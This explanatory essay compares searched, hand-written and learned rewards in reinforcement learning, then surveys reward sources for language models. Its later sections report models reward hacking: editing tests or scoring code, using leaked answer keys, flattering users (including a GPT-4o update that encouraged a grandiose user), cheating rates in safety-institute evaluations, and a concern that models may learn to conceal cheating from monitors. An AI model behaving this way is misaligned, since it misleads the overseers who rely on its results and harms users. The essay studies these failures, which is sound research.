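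Most later experiments stop training after a fixed number of steps, which makes the effects hard to tell apart. On Metoyer's first task, agents trained only on the task reward solved it in 8 of 20 runs within two million steps, while agents trained on the CMA-ES reward solved it in all 20. The agents trained only on the task reward might have caught up with more training, or some of them might never have found the key.

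*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures how far each searched reward is from the benchmark's hand-written one, on a scale where 0 means that both favour the same best policies. On a set of robot-arm tasks, three of the four search methods had an average distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds of search did not bring the rewards closer to the hand-written ones, and the closer rewards did not produce better agents. Ma and colleagues likewise found little relation in Gran Turismo between a reward's similarity to the expert one and the driver's results. The searches evidently produced different rewards that teach much the same tasks.

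Behavior that does well on the fixed score can still be far from what people wanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots. Of 67 recordings of a humanoid robot on walking and crawling tasks, 9 reached at least 75% of the target on the benchmark's reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural. They then earned a similar reward with simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place. Another robot did well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

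The panel had only two members, but the scratching robot's behavior was clearly undesirable. The hand-written score was flawed, and the search passed that flaw on to the agents. Using an AI judge instead may not solve the problem. The judge disagreed most with the benchmark about the highest-scoring robots, though the sample was too small to be sure of this. In some tasks the judge also could not see what mattered, such as how hard a robot was pressing.

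### Whether the advantage grows with computation

The bitter lesson predicts that the advantage of searched rewards over hand-written ones will widen as computation grows. No study seems to have measured this. Doing so would require training agents on both kinds of reward at several compute budgets, and counting the computation used for the search separately from that used to train each agent. Existing experiments give only hints, which differ depending on where the extra computation goes.

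Trying more candidates probably brings smaller and smaller gains. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. A search that learns from earlier candidates may do better, but in the comparison of six methods, later rounds also added less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. One method used a tenth as much training as the others and did worse, but by less than the researchers had expected.

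Shrinking gains don't refute the bitter lesson, since a search that improves slowly can still outperform a fixed formula. The gains also shrink partly because of the tests, since an agent that already succeeds every time can't score any higher.

Some of the apparent gain from trying more candidates is luck. Metoyer's best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search but only 0.587 in new runs. The scores of the other two CMA-ES finalists also fell, while those of all three random finalists rose, and the best random candidate finished slightly ahead. Metoyer suspects that the search had favoured lucky runs, although the new runs also differed in other ways. A larger search will find more lucky candidates, so it also needs more retesting.

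The advantage may shrink if the extra computation goes into each agent instead. The researchers who compared the six methods deliberately used a modest learning algorithm on the robot-arm tasks. A stronger one solves several of these tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would have hidden the differences between rewards. This agrees with Sorg's argument that an agent with fewer limits needs less help from its reward. The advantage could return on harder tasks, but testing this would require making the tasks harder as the agents improved.

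A third possibility is to use a more capable language model to write the rewards. Eureka used GPT-4 in 2023 and the 2026 comparison used only Claude Opus 5, but their tasks and learning algorithms were too different to show what the better model contributed. If better models write better rewards, this would fit the bitter lesson in one respect, since the improvement would come from computation and learning. But much of what such a model learns about rewards comes from people who wrote them by hand.

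A first test of scaling could be inexpensive. Metoyer's 1,560 runs cost about $22 in computing, so searching ten times as many candidates would cost roughly $220, and a hundred times as many roughly $2,200. The results at each size could be compared with the hand-designed drives.

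## Where the reward comes from in the training of language models

Metoyer's search cost about $22. A single reinforcement-learning run for a language model cost the equivalent of $202,000, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and developers have since scaled up such runs rapidly. Language models are therefore the largest test so far of where a reward should come from. The test is untidy because companies choose rewards to build products, not to compare rewards under controlled conditions.

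A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the prompt is the state, the reply is the action, and the model usually gets one reward for the whole reply. Unlike a chess game, a conversation has no built-in score to use as the reward, so developers have taken it from people's comparisons, fixed checks, other models' judgements and the model's own answers.

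### Reward models trained on comparisons

The best-known method is to train a reward model on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. The standard version uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

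Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If a user asks how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, and the reward model scores one reply 2 and another 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first.

| Reply the person prefers | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The one with a score of 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| The one with a score of 1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

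If the person prefers the second reply, the correction to the scores is almost three times as large as it would be if they preferred the first. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that a reply is good.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. It used comparisons for about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, which then scored the language model's replies to about 31,000 prompts. To keep the language model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

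reward = r − β log( π(reply) / π_ref(reply) )

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to the reply. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become eight times as likely loses 0.1 × 2.08 ≈ 0.21 points. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and uses β log(π/π_ref) as the reward.

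With either method, people no longer write the rule that computes the reward, but they supply the comparisons and the prompts and set the size of β. Lambert draws the reward model where the usual diagram has the environment, and the reward is still external in the textbook's sense.

### Fixed checks

For some prompts, a program can check whether a reply is correct, and the result can serve as the reward. Ai2, a research institute, used these verifiable rewards in a short final stage of training its 2024 model Tülu 3, with about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek soon made them the main source of learning for its model R1-Zero.

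R1-Zero received two rewards of equal weight. One was for accuracy: a rule compared the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or a computer ran the model's program on a set of tests. The other was for format, such as putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The model wrote 16 replies to each problem, and training favoured those that beat the group's average:

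advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 replies are correct and all have the right format, each correct reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model has no difference in reward to learn from. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

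R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, yet R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions, check its steps and try other approaches. As with AlphaZero, people set the goal and the model learned how to reach it, but R1-Zero, unlike AlphaZero, had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code.

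DeepSeek says it didn't use neural reward models on these tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take a lot of computation and complicate the training process. Only the first reason concerns the quality of the reward. The others concern computation and complexity, and should matter less as computation gets cheaper.

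People still supply the problems, the answer keys and the tests. For a sum, the right answer is the whole goal, but a set of tests covers only a sample of what a program should do. A sorting program could pass ten tests by storing the ten expected outputs.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which checking answers against a key does not penalize. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek used the older method of writing a reward by hand, adding one equal to the share of words in the target language. In a trial on a smaller model, this slightly lowered coding performance but made the text easier to read.

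Many questions have no answer that a simple rule can check. Su and colleagues, as quoted on the company Apolo's blog, found that only about 60% of maths problems and 45% of questions from several subjects have a single numerical answer suitable for such a rule. Rules also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, a study of mathematical reasoning, found that this weakness holds back training more as the language model improves.

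### Judges that apply written principles

A language model can judge replies when no rule can. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, for example that a reply should be truthful and not encourage violence. A language model sees two replies and a principle and picks the better reply. A reward model then learns from these choices in the usual way.

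Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a language model can learn during training to exploit a consistent bias, such as a preference for long replies.

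Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric includes a hard rule that there must be exactly five artifacts, and looser principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. A judge model marks which criteria a reply meets. In a simple version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1 and the reply meets the first and the last, the reward is 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

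Another language model usually writes the rubric. In one science example, that model gets the question and an ideal answer and must produce 7 to 20 weighted criteria, with negative weights for common mistakes. Someone still has to supply the model's instructions and the ideal answer.

A rubric breaks one vague judgement into many narrow ones, some of which a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed checks wherever possible and shows the judge model only the material it needs for each criterion, which leaves less room for shortcuts. But a rubric usually scores a reply before anyone has acted on it, unlike the user-guided reward network that Silver and Sutton proposed.

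### The model's own votes and confidence

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists "self-reward" as a third family, alongside rewards from models and from rules. One form of self-reward is a vote, in which the language model answers the same question many times and each reply that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1.

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer can work because the most common answer is often better than a typical one. R1-Zero got 77.9% on AIME with single answers and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the majority of 16. But training on the vote strengthens whatever answer is already common. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model gives five independent replies, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time,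 and training will mostly reinforce the mistake.

A reward for confidence has a similar weakness. If the reward is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, a wrong answer with a probability of 95% gets a higher reward than a right answer with a probability of 60%.

When a model is rewarded for its confidence or for agreement among its own answers, people supply little more than the questions and the assumption that confidence or agreement is a sign of truth. This comes closest to taking people out of the reward, but it also comes close to breaking the textbook's rule that a learner must not control its own reward. A model that answered "7" to every question would always match its own majority answer and be rewarded for it. To notice this, developers need a measure that doesn't depend on the model's own answers.

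### What laboratories reported using

Rewards for language models first came from learned reward models, and reasoning models then moved to fixed checks. DeepSeek combined the two in R1 because R1-Zero, which it had trained with fixed checks alone, produced text that was hard to read and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. R1's training used fixed checks for reasoning and reward models for general requests. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another DeepSeek model, and the one for safety learned from 106,000 examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

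| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The large gains are on general requests, where the reward models applied. However, a version of GPT-4 judged both benchmarks for these requests, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect its comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect what AI judges like. People also liked R1. A week after its release, it shared first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models.

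By 2026, several laboratories had added another source of feedback. Lambert describes reports on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5, all of which follow a method that Xiaomi had documented first. The laboratory trains separate specialists, for example in mathematics or coding, with a lot of reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 had nine and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. A single final model then writes its own replies and gets feedback on each word from the relevant specialist:

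feedback = log(specialist's probability for the word) − log(final model's probability for it)

If the specialist gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the final model gives it 0.25, the feedback is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the specialist instead gives it 0.1, the feedback is about −0.92. This feedback is learned, since it comes from a trained network. But the specialist also had to learn from something, so where the reward originally comes from depends on how the specialist was trained.

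Some training for coding also uses learned judgement, even though checks are easiest to write there. The software company Cursor trained its model Composer 2.5 on whether the model's code was correct, but also had a judge model look through the attempts for common bugs and insert hints.

These reports come mostly from makers of open-weight models. According to Lambert, the developers of the most complex models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have not published their full training recipes, but he says that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and that OpenAI trains reasoning models to refer to written policies. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of their training relies on each kind of reward.

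### Optimizing a learned reward too hard

Researchers can test any source of reward by training a model on it and tracking the model's quality with a separate measure that plays no part in training. If the reward rises while the separate measure falls, the model has probably found a flaw in the reward.

Anthropic ran an early version of this test in 2022. It split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model using only the first reward model. At first, the language model's scores rose on both reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also credits Gao and colleagues with showing that optimizing hard against a learned reward model leads to reward hacking. Lambert considers some of this unavoidable because a learned reward only approximates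 what people want.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it encouraged a user who felt they were both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert explains that people's comparisons of replies can reinforce such behaviour if people favour supportive replies over accurate ones.

DeepSeek found the same pattern when it trained with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declined. Programming contests don't measure helpfulness, so part of the decline could be a trade-off between helpfulness and programming skill. DeepSeek still treated it as reward hacking and limited the number of training steps.

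*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* compares both kinds of check more directly, on mathematics. Model judges were considerably more accurate than rules on a fixed collection of answers. But when a language model was trained against these judges, it found patterns that made them accept wrong answers, and its reward rose without a matching improvement in its answers. A judge's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training.

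Rubrics have not eliminated reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one judge and evaluated them with a panel of three others. When the training judge was weak, much of the gain did not carry over to the panel. The weak judge gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied something it had to state. A stronger judge made fewer such errors. But even strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, while judges without the rubric preferred the model as it was before training.

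The second failure is harder to fix. Suppose a rubric for a medical question lists eight facts that the reply should contain but has no criterion against false statements. A reply with all eight facts and several dangerous errors gets full marks, however carefully the judge applies the rubric. Using more computation for the judge doesn't help. A better rubric might, but a person or another model has to identify what is missing.

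*Rubric Dropout* likewise found that reward and independently measured quality diverged. To counter this, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, while scoring all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. An exploit of the judge's errors on one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is in use.

### Cheating on fixed checks

Models also exploit fixed checks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer that the evaluators used to check the models' work. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make cheating difficult.

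*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts models trained on verifiable rewards, which mostly game explicit rules, with models trained on rubrics, which flatter the user, praise their own answers or write at length to score higher. Gaming explicit rules is often easier to prove, since an altered test file, for example, leaves a trace.

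In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems where they could easily cheat, for example by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. In clear cases, a language-model judge detected the cheating very well, and extra hidden tests added little. Such judges could make fixed checks more reliable, though they may do worse once a model trains against them.

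Cheating remained common in 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government institute AISI, reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time.

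The security startup Gray Swan publishes rates for newer models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* give these rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
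| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. This was the lowest rate on that benchmark, and the next lowest was 39%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warns that training may teach models to evade monitoring, in which case a low rate could partly reflect better concealment.

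The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table suggest that a model can learn from reinforcement at large scale without cheating often. They don't show how its developers achieved this. Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when they get a reward for passing a check without doing the task. But developers train on several kinds of reward, and these benchmarks test the finished model, so the rates don't show how much of the cheating came from fixed checks.

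### Two readings of the return to fixed checks

The success of reasoning models can seem to vindicate the given reward. Developers could have used a learned reward but instead rewarded models for matching an answer key, and mathematical performance rose sharply. Many also dropped the penalty for moving away from the original model, which Lambert attributes partly to longer training runs and partly to rewards that were less prone to over-optimization. On this reading, people should state the goal exactly and leave the rest to learning, as they did with AlphaZero.

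The other reading is that fixed checks won only where success is easy to test. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, reinforcement-learning researcher Emma Jordan contrasts mathematics and code, which have verifiable answers, with people's subjective reading preferences. DeepSeek says reliable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks such as writing, and hopes for a robust reward model. It first avoided reward models but used them later in the same project, and rubrics have since extended learned judgement to science and medicine.

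The second reading fits the record better, but it supports the bitter lesson less than it may seem to. Developers returned to learned judgement for writing and conversation because nobody had a usable check for them, so its return doesn't show that it works better than a check. In mathematics, where both were tried, the learned judge was more accurate at first but failed when used in training. The first reading doesn't support hand-written rewards in general either. An answer key for thousands of problems is more like a set of labels than an engineer's formula, and the formula used to discourage language mixing made R1 easier to read but slightly reduced its performance.

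The two readings predict different results as learned judges get larger. One could test this on software, where the most trustworthy measure of quality, such as whether a program runs for six months without a serious fault, comes too late to train on. Researchers would train copies of one language model on the best available test suite and other copies on learned judges of several sizes, with increasing amounts of training. They would use the six-month results only to compare the trained models. If the first reading is right, the quality of models trained on learned judges should peak and then fall, whatever the judge's size, while models trained on the test suite keep improving. If the second is right, the peak should come later and be higher with larger judges, until the models trained on them overtake those trained on the test suite.

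Laboratories' own reports could provide evidence that is easier to get. DeepSeek stopped using its preference reward after 400 steps. It would favour the second reading if other laboratories can train on learned rewards for many thousands of steps while independent measures of quality keep rising, and the first if they instead keep this training short and put their effort into making open-ended tasks checkable.
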